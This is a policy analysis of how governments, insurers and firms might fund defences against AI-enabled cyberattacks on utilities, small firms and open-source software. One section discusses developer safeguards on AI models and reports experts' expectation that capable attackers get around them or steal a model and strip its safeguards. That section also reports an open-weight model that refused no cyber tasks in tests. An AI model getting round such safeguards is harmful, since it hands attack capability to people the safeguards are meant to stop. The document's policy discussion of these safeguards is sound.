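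The Community Cyber Resilience Foundation has the clearest budget. The consultancy Accenture, the security company Dragos and the training organisation SANS Institute are putting in $10 million, or about $20,000 for each of 500 utilities, according to *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* (Greig, 2026). Utilities with less than $100 million in annual revenue can apply, and the founders say 97 per cent of utilities qualify. If the same share of the country's 50,000 community water systems qualifies, the 500 places would cover about 1 per cent of those eligible, and helping them all at the same rate would cost nearly $1 billion.

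The founders say the money will support services that more than 100 million Americans rely on. Across 500 utilities, that would average 200,000 people each, but about nine in ten community water systems serve 10,000 or fewer. The scheme would have to favour the largest eligible utilities to reach 100 million people.

Two of the founders also have a commercial interest. Accenture agreed in June to buy a majority stake in Dragos (Alspach, 2026, *Accenture Aims For OT Security Push With Dragos Deal*). Utilities that get used to Dragos's free tools may later pay for them. That doesn't make the tools less useful, but a utility should ask what they will cost when the free period ends.

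### The shortage of staff and money

Rural water utilities are very short of money and usually have no security experts, according to *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026). Free security software doesn't make up for the lack of experts, because someone has to read its alerts and know which ones matter.

Hiring a specialist for every community water system, at an assumed $150,000 a year each, would cost $7.5 billion a year. If every fifty systems shared one, the total would be $150 million a year. The Water Watch Center similarly pays security firms to monitor many utilities. Sharing is less useful in an emergency, when all fifty systems might need the same person. A specialist who can log in to fifty utilities is also an attractive target for attackers.

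Regulation could require utilities to act, but it wouldn't fund the work. Large power companies already have to meet federal security standards. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems, then withdrew the instruction after several states and water associations sued. A minimum rule requiring utilities to take controllers off the internet and change default passwords would cost little and would probably have prevented many of the summer's attacks. Utilities would usually need outside money to separate networks or replace old controllers.

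### Who would take charge

CISA coordinates the civilian response to a major cyberattack but can't give orders to other agencies. In CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, Andrew Faulhaber proposes giving a lead agency such as CISA more authority. He also wants a physical operations centre where CISA, the Energy Department, the FBI, the armed forces, intelligence agencies and state officials can work together, because an attack might disable the networks they use to communicate.

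Giving CISA more authority could create a conflict during an attack on the grid, because the energy secretary already has emergency powers over power companies. CISA might want a utility to stay offline until investigators had removed the intruders, while the Energy Department wanted the power back on. The government would need to decide in advance who had the final say, and rehearse that arrangement.

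Faulhaber also recommends more exercises with private companies, which own most critical infrastructure and usually don't have to cooperate with the government. He wants threat information to be free. Funding cuts have led some centres that share it to charge membership fees, which small utilities are least able to pay.

CISA may struggle to take on a larger role. It lost about a third of its staff in 2025. In June 2026 it had only an acting chief, Nick Andersen, who called major disruptions to infrastructure inevitable (Geller, 2026, *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*). In its October strategy, CISA promised more attention to supplier risks but mentioned AI only briefly (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*).

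Companies have begun to organise some of the planning themselves. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, an industry group launched in May, mainly aims to change how the country prepares for a major cyber crisis, according to Geller (2026) in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*. The alliance can help companies agree on what to do, but only the government can order a power company to disconnect from its neighbours or protect it from the lawsuits that follow.

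## Defences for ordinary firms

If losses across the economy mattered most, the best investment would be in cheap protections that many firms could adopt. Security specialists have recommended most of these protections for years. Firms neglect them partly because other people bear much of the cost of a breach, so this approach also requires deciding who should pay.

### Which protections reduce losses

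Insurers and brokers have some of the best evidence, because they can compare their clients' security with later claims. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan did this for twelve measures. These are some of the results that Computer Weekly and Cybersecurity Dive reported, with the last column worked out from the second:

| Measure | How many times less likely a damaging attack was | Equivalent cut in risk |
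|---|---|---|
| Hardening (turning off features and connections that nobody needs) | 5.58 | 82 per cent |
| Tight control of administrators' accounts | 2.92 | 66 per cent |
| Software that detects intruders on each computer | 2.23 | 55 per cent |
| Patching serious flaws | 2.19 | 54 per cent |
| A second proof of identity for all important logins | 1.4 | 29 per cent |

These are correlations, and some of the apparent benefit probably comes from firms being careful in general. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that firms that rehearsed their response to a breach were 13 per cent less likely to suffer a serious one. A rehearsal can't keep an intruder out, so these firms must have differed in other ways too. The ranking also changed between 2023, when staff training was one of the less effective measures, and 2025, when it came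 fourth. The top of the list is more reliable, because *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) reviewed many such studies and found that exposing fewer systems to attack consistently came first and fast patching second.

Automatic updates make patching fast without relying on anyone to remember. Attackers got in through flawed software in 38 per cent of ransomware attacks on clients of the insurer Coalition in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026), so even perfect patching would not have prevented most of them. Automatic updates can also spread a supplier's mistake, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024, but a supplier can limit the damage by updating a few machines first. If CrowdStrike had first tried its faulty update on 1 per cent of the computers that crashed, it would have disabled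 only about 85,000.

Microsoft researchers found in 2023 that a second proof of identity cut the risk of an account takeover by about 99 per cent, compared with Marsh's 29 per cent. The results are compatible because Microsoft measured the risk to individual accounts, while Marsh measured the risk to whole firms. An attacker needs only one unprotected account, like the one at Colonial Pipeline, so a firm that protects 199 of its 200 accounts may still be easy to break into. Firms can also remove login pages from the public internet. Coalition's clients with an exposed login page for a virtual private network, which lets staff connect from home, were three to four times as likely to have an incident.

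Backups reduce the damage after an attack succeeds. The average loss on Coalition's ransomware claims fell by 19 per cent in 2025, to $262,000, and 86 per cent of victims refused to pay. Help Net Security links the fall to better backups. Backups must be out of an intruder's reach, with their own passwords, and firms must practise restoring whole systems from them. But backups don't help with stolen data. Attacks that only locked data cost an average of $138,000, those that only stole it cost $205,000, and those that did both cost $299,000. Attacks that did both made up 70 per cent of ransomware claims. Firms can reduce the harm from theft by keeping less sensitive data and encrypting what they keep.

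Hijacked email accounts and fraudulent payments accounted for 58 per cent of Coalition's claims, and updates and backups do little to prevent them. Before changing a supplier's bank details, a firm can phone the supplier on a known number to confirm the change. If the money has already gone, acting quickly can help recover it. Coalition recovered $21.8 million for its clients in 2025, an average of $202,000 per successful case.

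Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme combines several of these protections. To get a certificate, a firm must have firewalls, secure settings, up-to-date software, limits on who can use which accounts, and protection against malicious software. The UK government's *Businesses urged to “lock the door” on cyber criminals* says that certified organisations made 92 per cent fewer insurance claims. It doesn't explain the method behind this figure, and the true effect is likely to be smaller because firms that volunteer for a certificate are probably more careful than average. The five requirements leave out backups and staff training. According to *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024), training would have helped in 23 of the 45 incidents it analysed.

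The scheme's larger problem is that few firms join. In early 2024, about 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations had a certificate, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. Many of the others are one-person businesses, but with so few firms certified, even a perfect scheme would barely reduce national losses.

Software that is secure when sold protects even firms that do nothing to defend themselves. Android is one of the clearest measured examples. Google's programmers began writing more of its new code in languages that prevent common memory-handling mistakes, and the share of Android's vulnerabilities that came from such mistakes fell from 76 per cent in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024. Google did not have to rewrite all its old code, because new code tends to contain the most flaws.

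### Why firms spend too little

About 1.54 per cent of Coalition's clients made a claim in 2025, and the average loss was $116,000. Spread across all clients, that is roughly $1,800 each. A measure that halved these losses would save the average client about $900 a year, which would pay for very little of a specialist's time.

A security measure can save everyone else much more than it saves the firm that buys it. Suppose a measure costs $40,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a serious breach from 3 to 1 per cent. If a breach would cost the firm $1 million, the measure saves it an average of $20,000 a year, so the firm won't buy it. If the breach would also cost the firm's customers $4 million, four times the firm's own loss, as in the study of NotPetya, the total saving averages $100,000 a year, well above the measure's price.

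Software makers have a similar reason to underspend on security, because their contracts usually limit what they owe customers. Delta Air Lines said the CrowdStrike outage cost it $500 million, but CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped CrowdStrike's liability in the single-digit millions. In 2025, a Georgia judge allowed Delta to sue for gross negligence, but few customers can afford such a case. Buyers also can't easily tell secure software from insecure, so a maker that spends more on security may struggle to charge more for its software.

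### Liability for software makers

In her paper for CSIS, Surnow asks the government to decide whether software makers can be liable for insecure products, as car makers can be for unsafe cars. She notes that SolarWinds was not held liable for a 2020 attack that spread through its software. The main argument for liability is that a maker can fix a flaw once for every customer, while customers usually can't inspect the code.

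However, nobody can write complex software without flaws, and a court would have to decide which flaws a careful maker should have caught. A customer who ignored a patch may also be to blame for some of the loss. A small maker could not pay for a disaster on the scale of NotPetya, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it only up to the value of the company. Volunteers who give their code away might stop if they could be sued over it.

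In 2023 the Biden administration proposed a compromise that would give software makers some protection from lawsuits if they followed recognised practices. Congress did not pass it. AI could make such a standard easier to apply, because a court could ask why a maker had not run a cheap AI scan that would have found the flaw.

The European Union has gone further with a revised directive that makes software companies liable for defects even without proof of negligence. Member states must apply it to products sold after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim, for harms such as injury, damaged property and lost personal files, so a shop that loses a week of sales can't use it.

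### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act relies on regulators more than lawsuits. It came into force in December 2024 and covers most connected hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to tell the authorities within 24 hours when they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. From 11 December 2027, they must also:

- design products securely and sell them without known exploitable flaws;
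- turn on automatic security updates by default, where this suits the product;
- normally provide security updates for at least five years.

Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act should help firms with no security staff, because they don't have to do anything to benefit. Firms outside Europe may benefit too, since many makers won't want to maintain a less secure version for other markets. But the design rules don't apply to most products sold before the 2027 date, and the Act doesn't cover many purely online services. Small makers may find the paperwork expensive. Security researchers also warned that the government databases of unpatched flaws would attract spies.

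When the European Commission proposed the law in 2022, it estimated that compliance would cost about €29 billion and that companies would save €180 billion to €290 billion a year from fewer incidents. The savings estimate seems optimistic, because even the lower figure is well above the earlier rough estimate of $100 billion a year worldwide, although that estimate left out most lost business. The design rules do not yet apply, so nobody can measure their effect.

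### Duties of care for firms

A government could also require firms to protect themselves adequately. Firms that are attacked already face some lawsuits. CSIS mentions government cases against Change Healthcare and Equifax, but these mainly concern customers' data. American and English courts usually reject negligence claims by people who had no contract with the firm and lost only money. A café that loses its customers when hackers close the factory next door would therefore usually get no compensation from the factory.

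A wider duty would give firms a reason to consider other people's losses. The objection is that it punishes the victim of a crime, which Surnow considers unfair when the firm took reasonable care and its software supplier was at fault. A vague duty would be hard for a small firm to follow, while a detailed one could become a checklist that falls behind attackers' methods. Ohio offers an incentive instead. Under a 2018 law, a business that follows a recognised security standard has a defence if customers sue over a data breach.

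Large customers can impose similar duties by contract, which can reach thousands of small firms without a new law. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* says that organisations that require their suppliers to get a certificate have fewer incidents involving those suppliers, though these organisations may also choose suppliers more carefully in other ways.

### Security as a service

Small firms may not get access to the strongest AI models, or have staff who can use them. Surnow suggests in her CSIS paper that AI companies or trusted third parties could sell "security-as-a-service". The provider would use a powerful model to scan a client's network for flaws, without giving the client control of the model. Small and foreign firms could then get some of the model's benefits while the developer still restricted who could use it.

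A scan doesn't fix anything, though, so the service would need to include repairs or advice that a busy owner could follow. It would also have to be very cheap, because at Coalition's average loss, halving a client's risk would save the client only about $900 a year on average.

The provider's access also creates a risk that its clients share. In 2021 criminals exploited a flaw in Kaseya software that many IT companies used to manage their clients' computers, and spread ransomware to as many as 1,500 businesses.

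### What insurers can and cannot cover

Insurance replaces an uncertain large loss with a predictable payment. This works well when attacks are separate. In the earlier example of 100,000 firms, an insurer would need about $100 million beyond its expected claims if the attacks were separate, but $99 billion if one attack hit every firm at once. Other insurers can't share this risk as easily as they share the risk of a hurricane, because their clients use the same operating systems and cloud providers.

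Insurers already face small versions of this problem. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) traced more than 5,000 claims from 2020 to 2024 to just over 150 shared events, or about 33 claims per event. The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) simulated much larger ones:

| Simulated attack | Yearly premiums of the insurers | Average yearly loss | Loss in a 1-in-1,000 year |
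|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware through an email provider, 23 small insurers | $0.34 billion | $0.02 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Mass cancellation of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, 13 larger insurers | $2.66 billion | $0.12 billion | $13.9 billion |
| Ransomware worm in a common operating system, 61 insurers | $4.17 billion | $0.24 billion | $49.2 billion |

In the simulation, claims from the worm averaged only 6 per cent of a year's premiums, but in a 1-in-1,000 year they came to nearly twelve years' worth. Nobody can check an estimate for such a rare year against experience, and the simulation ignored policy exclusions, which would reduce what insurers owed.

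Cyber insurance usually excludes some of the worst events. Insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck for much of its $1.4 billion NotPetya claim because they considered the attack an act of war. New Jersey courts ruled against them because the war exclusion was worded for conventional warfare. Lloyd's has since told its insurers to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Many policies also exclude failures of infrastructure such as electricity. A firm insured against ordinary ransomware could therefore get nothing if a hostile state caused a blackout.

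Most losses are uninsured. In May 2026 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, compared about $3 billion of American cyber insurance claims in 2023 with a government estimate that malicious cyber activity cost the economy $57 billion to $109 billion in 2016. On those figures, insurers pay for roughly 3 to 5 per cent of the damage.

Insurers could also make clients safer by charging careless ones more. FDD's *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026) argues that this has mostly failed, because insurers rely on what clients say about their own security and seldom check. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), however, finds that the best quarter of cyber insurers paid out 29 per cent less of their premiums in claims than the market average, and attributes part of the gap to the controls and advice they give clients. But an insurer can also get good results by turning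 risky firms away, which doesn't make those firms safer.

### A public backstop

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers began to exclude terrorism. Congress responded with a programme that requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and commits the government to sharing the largest losses. Once the government certifies an act of terrorism and the industry's losses pass $200 million, each insurer pays a deductible and the government pays 80 per cent of the rest, up to a yearly limit of $100 billion for the whole programme. The government can recover its money through a surcharge on insurance policies.

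This programme can cover a cyberattack only if the government certifies it as terrorism, and the government has never certified any attack. A worm released by criminals for money might not qualify, and an accident like CrowdStrike's would not. FDD therefore wants a separate programme that starts when total cyber losses pass a set amount, whoever caused them. In return for cover, insurers would have to share anonymised data on attacks and on victims' security. The new programme would not cover war or other risks that insurers already exclude, so it would help more with a criminal worm than with a state's attack on the grid.

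FDD argues that insurers could sell more cover at lower prices if they did not have to hold so much money against a catastrophe. Opponents doubt that the market needs a backstop. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that cyber insurance has stayed profitable despite major incidents, and U.S. Treasury figures show that total American premiums fell by 7 per cent in 2024, largely because prices fell. Neither fact is strong evidence about a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. A backstop could also give insurers less reason to avoid relying on a few shared suppliers.

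FDD (2025) claimed that a backstop could cost taxpayers virtually nothing, because a surcharge would repay the government. That depends on who pays the surcharge. If insurers covered the first $10 billion of the simulated worm's $49.2 billion in losses and the government paid 80 per cent of the rest, the government would pay about $31 billion. American cyber premiums were $9.1 billion in 2024, so a 10 per cent surcharge on them would take 34 years to raise that much. A 1 per cent surcharge on all American property and casualty insurance would take about three years, but most of the people paying it would have no cyber cover.

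FDD had wanted Congress to create the backstop when it renewed the terrorism programme, and had asked the Treasury to recommend one in its June 2026 report. The Treasury instead recorded that some insurers and businesses supported a separate programme while others thought it premature, and promised further study. In September Senator Elizabeth Warren backed the renewal but called cyber unfinished business (Recamara, 2026, *Warren backs TRIA renewal but flags cyber and NBCR as unfinished business*). On 8 December the House passed the Senate's bill to extend the terrorism programme to 2034 and sent it to President Trump (Hemenway, 2026, *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*). The bill does not create a separate cyber programme, so a backstop would need a separate law.

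## Controls on AI models and the division of a defence budget

Some defences protect both infrastructure and ordinary firms: repairing shared software before attackers find its flaws, giving trusted defenders early access to new models, and preventing models from helping attackers. But a government still has to divide limited money between these defences and those that protect only one kind of target.

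### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 so that defenders could use Mythos before criminals had anything similar. About 50 organisations used the model to search their own code, while Anthropic searched open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Within weeks the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*, a summary of a Reuters report, puts the total from April to July at more than 100,000.

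Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until it is fixed. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 severe flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Developers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, so it was still early, but some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Companies repairing their own code moved much faster, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Security, a scanning tool based on a weaker model.

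The backlog in open-source software then grew. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger, which on 2 November listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. In the previous two months the ledger had gained almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

Data from VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, suggest that the ledger omits many fixes. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. More than 1,600 findings were duplicates, and other people may have fixed some of those. The ledger also omits repairs that Glasswing's partners made to their own products. But even if the true number of open-source fixes were ten times the ledger's, about 94 per cent of the findings would still be unfixed or unconfirmed.

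Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if patches had reached users before attackers could exploit the flaws, so it is not enough to show whether Anthropic exaggerated.

Checking the model's findings takes skilled people a lot of time. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), people had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 possible flaws when the company began offering open-source projects free scans in October. Projects that sign up receive reports that nobody has checked, so their maintainers have to check them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports, rated six as low-severity flaws and had not yet assessed the other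 nine. Programmers have examined curl closely for years, so other projects may get more useful reports.

Maintainers can also remove unneeded features, which removes any flaws in that code without anyone having to find them. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) reports on an attempt to do this in 25 open-source projects. The security researcher Halvar Flake called the approach "the one thing that reliably works". Insurers' claims data also support it.

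### Whom Glasswing protects

In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including companies in power, water, health care and communications. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

This test favours large organisations, but many of them supply software to small ones. When a browser maker uses Mythos to fix its product, an accountancy practice outside Glasswing gets the fix in the next update. Glasswing may therefore do more to prevent one attack from hitting thousands of firms than its list of members suggests.

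It does less for anyone who depends on unusual software. Carlini and colleagues expected AI to make programs with only a few thousand users worth attacking, and the makers of such programs would fail a test based on 100 million people. Most American water systems would also fail it, because each serves too few people.

Anthropic accepts that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need advanced cyber tools, about a thousand times Glasswing's membership. In October it expanded a separate scheme for vetted security professionals, which has three levels of access (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). A small firm could benefit by hiring a security company with access, much as Surnow proposed, if it could afford the fee.

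### What safeguards and a head start can do

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can train it to refuse harmful requests, screen users' requests, and ban those who misuse it. These safeguards also obstruct defenders, because a request to find a flaw in a program looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or a defender. Anthropic says its generally available models block most cyber work. In her paper for CSIS, Surnow reports complaints from prominent security researchers that such limits have made public models nearly useless to them.

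In its survey on worms, GovAI asked how much two policies would help once AI could give a quarter of moderately skilled hackers an elite exploit. Under the first, the developer would keep the model closed and add safeguards. Under the second, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three organisations that pay researchers to find flaws would get unrestricted access for four months, while everyone else used a version with safeguards. After the four months, the developer would publish the model's weights.

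Halstead and Righetti report that the median expert and the median superforecaster both thought either policy would make a $10 billion worm less likely than immediate open release would. But respondents disagreed widely about the size of the reduction, and some expected it to be very small.

Respondents thought safeguards would mainly stop hobbyists and lone hackers, while more capable attackers would get around them. Many also worried that a sophisticated group would steal the model, remove its safeguards and sell exploits to others. If the respondents are right, safeguards protect ordinary firms from unskilled criminals better than they protect a power grid from a hostile state. Safeguards could still help protect the grid by making it harder for groups less cautious than states to acquire a state's abilities.

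Several respondents doubted that four months was long enough, and repair times support them. Severe open-source flaws that Mythos found took two weeks to patch on average, and Halstead and Righetti think that 90 per cent of users of popular software install a patch within another two weeks to three months. If defenders take a month to find a flaw, the whole process therefore takes between two and four and a half months. If they find it in the third month, most users might not have the patch until two months after the model's release.

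Events since April provide a rough test of a head start for defenders. Glasswing's first partners had Mythos for about seven months before an open-weight model matched a later version of it on simulated company networks. Even seven months was not long enough to repair most of the open-source flaws. The large software companies, which would also get the head start in GovAI's version, seem to have used the time better.

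### Open-weight models

The open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in October 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Mythos 5, the version Anthropic released in June. On a small simulated company network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, too small a difference to show that Kimi was better. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported that each success cost about $42. The networks had no active defenders, and neither model could complete Zero Energy, the harder range that OpenAI's models had solved.

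Moonshot had tried to limit this ability. It said that it had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, and it tested the effect on exploiting real software flaws. The results come from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*:

| Open-weight model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3 per cent |
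| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts (not released) | 90.5 per cent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81 per cent |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival | 85.7 per cent |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. An attacker could use DeepSeek's model instead, so on this test the cuts lowered the best score available to attackers by less than five percentage points. They would have lowered it further if DeepSeek had made similar cuts.

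Removing material from a model's training data leaves less hidden skill for an attacker to unlock than teaching the model to refuse. In AISI's December tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the cyber tasks. Someone could still train the model on the missing material, but a hobbyist may lack the money and expertise to do so.

Governments can ask developers to submit open-weight models for testing before release, as happened with Kimi K3 in July. If a test found a dangerous ability, the developer could delay publication until defenders had installed more patches. But Western governments can't force a Chinese company to do this, and one country's rules would achieve little if developers elsewhere published equally capable models. Companies that rent out computing power could also watch for misuse. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most hobbyists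 would have to rent a server or use someone else's copy. A state or a rich criminal group could avoid this monitoring by buying its own machines.

Restricting open-weight models would also hurt defenders. A foreign firm that loses access to Mythos on Washington's orders can keep using an open-weight model to check its code, and a utility can run one without sending details of its network to another company. AISI therefore treats the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. In December it judged that its July estimate of the gap, four to seven months, had broadly held. Britain's NCSC expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027, so defenders' spending on repairs may do more good before then than after.

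### Why the next dollar matters

A defence budget prevents the most harm if each extra dollar goes where it reduces expected losses most. That depends on both the size of a threat and how much the money would reduce it, so the larger threat should not always get the next dollar. Suppose one threat costs $50 billion a year and another costs $2 billion. Spending an extra $100 million would prevent $50 million of losses if it reduced the larger threat by 0.1 per cent, but $200 million if it reduced the smaller one by 10 per cent.

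**Illustration: two programmes with invented figures.** A government has an extra $500 million a year, enough for either of these programmes:

- A small-firm programme helps firms turn on automatic updates and keep tested backups. Attacks on ordinary firms cost $50 billion a year, and the programme reduces that by 2 per cent, or $1 billion.
- A grid programme pays for separating control systems, spare equipment and practice at manual operation. It halves the yearly chance of a blackout that would cost $100 billion.

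If the chance of the blackout is 1 per cent a year, the grid programme prevents an expected loss of

(0.01 − 0.005) × $100 billion = $0.5 billion.

The better choice depends on that chance:

| Yearly chance of the blackout without the programme | Expected loss that the grid programme prevents | Expected loss that the small-firm programme prevents | Better use of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | $0.25 billion | $1 billion | Small firms |
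| 1 per cent | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | Small firms |
| 2 per cent | $1 billion | $1 billion | Equal |
| 4 per cent | $2 billion | $1 billion | Grid |

If the annual probability of a blackout is 4 per cent, the expected cost is $4 billion a year. This is less than a tenth of the losses of ordinary firms, but the grid programme is still better value. If the probability is 0.5 per cent, the programme costs twice as much as it saves.

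The threshold of 2 per cent also depends on the other assumptions. If the programme reduced the chance of a blackout by only a quarter, the threshold would rise to 4 per cent. Counting deaths at the rate estimated earlier from the Texas winter storm would lower the threshold to between 0.6 and 0.9 per cent, though that rate probably exaggerates the toll.

The government could also split the money. The first half of a programme's budget usually buys its cheapest and most useful measures, such as taking pump controllers off the internet. Suppose this half provides three-quarters of the benefit in each programme. If the blackout has a 2 per cent chance of happening, giving $250 million to each programme would prevent $1.5 billion of expected losses, while spending all $500 million on one would prevent $1 billion.

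On these figures, an even split beats funding either programme alone whenever the chance is between about 0.7 and 6 per cent. Two officials who put it at 1 and 5 per cent could both support an even split, despite disagreeing strongly about the danger. Their disagreement would matter more for a measure that works only when complete, because half the money might achieve almost nothing.

The value of repairing shared software depends less on the chance of a blackout, because repairs also reduce everyday losses, but they still have to compete with other defences on cost.

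### Where private owners have least reason to pay

Another argument is that public money should go where private owners have least reason to spend their own. If a bank would have bought better security anyway, a grant saves the bank money but prevents no attacks. The same grant prevents more harm if it pays for something useful that nobody would otherwise have bought.

Power companies seem to fit this description. Americans spend about $500 billion a year on electricity, or roughly $4 per person per day. During a blackout, the supplier loses that $4 and pays for repairs, while the economy loses about $143 per person per day at the rate implied by GovAI's grid report. A company that considered only its own losses would therefore spend far too little on preventing a long blackout.

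That is a good reason for the government to act, but taxpayers may not have to pay. Regulators can require large power companies to improve their security and let them recover the cost through customers' bills. The $500 million grid programme would cost about $1.50 per American per year.

The case for public money is stronger for small water systems. A specialist paid $150,000 a year would cost each resident $15 a year in a town of 10,000 people, and $150 in a town of 1,000. The town would also be paying to defend against foreign states, whose attacks may be meant to influence the national government. Other Americans would benefit from that defence without helping to pay for it.

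The case for direct help is weaker for small firms, although many of them are poorly defended. A shop that closes for a week after an attack bears much of the loss itself, so it already has a reason to keep backups, though its owner may lack the time or knowledge. A grant of £500 to each of the 5 million British organisations eligible for Cyber Essentials would cost £2.5 billion, and some would spend it on things they had already planned to buy. Free advice, or safer default settings in common products, would probably do more for less money. The case is stronger for a small firm that holds sensitive data about many people, or makes a part that a large factory can't do without, because an attack on it would mostly harm others.

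The argument applies best to shared open-source software. Suppose a repair costs $5,000 and saves each of 10,000 firms $10. It is worth $100,000 in total, but no single firm would pay $5,000 to save $10, and the volunteer who maintains the code earns nothing from the firms that use it. The same repair could protect both a hospital and a builders' merchant.

Glasswing's results suggest that this money should pay for checking and repairing flaws more than for finding them. Apple, Google and Microsoft each already pay outside researchers tens of millions of dollars for reporting flaws, according to Halstead and Righetti. If each of the 37,966 findings in Anthropic's ledger took two days of work at an assumed $1,000 a day, dealing with them all would cost about $76 million. Many are minor or false, so dealing with only the serious ones should cost much less.

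Large technology companies also depend on open-source code and can afford to help. Anthropic, for example, supports a project that helps maintainers deal with reports. If public grants led companies to withdraw such support, total funding would rise by less than the amount of the grants, so a government could offer to match what companies give.

Extra money can't quickly produce people whom maintainers trust to change their code. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer discovered that someone had spent about two years helping the overworked volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems, and had then hidden a backdoor in the software. A programme that rushed thousands of new helpers into such projects could introduce the kind of flaw, shared by many systems, that it was meant to remove.
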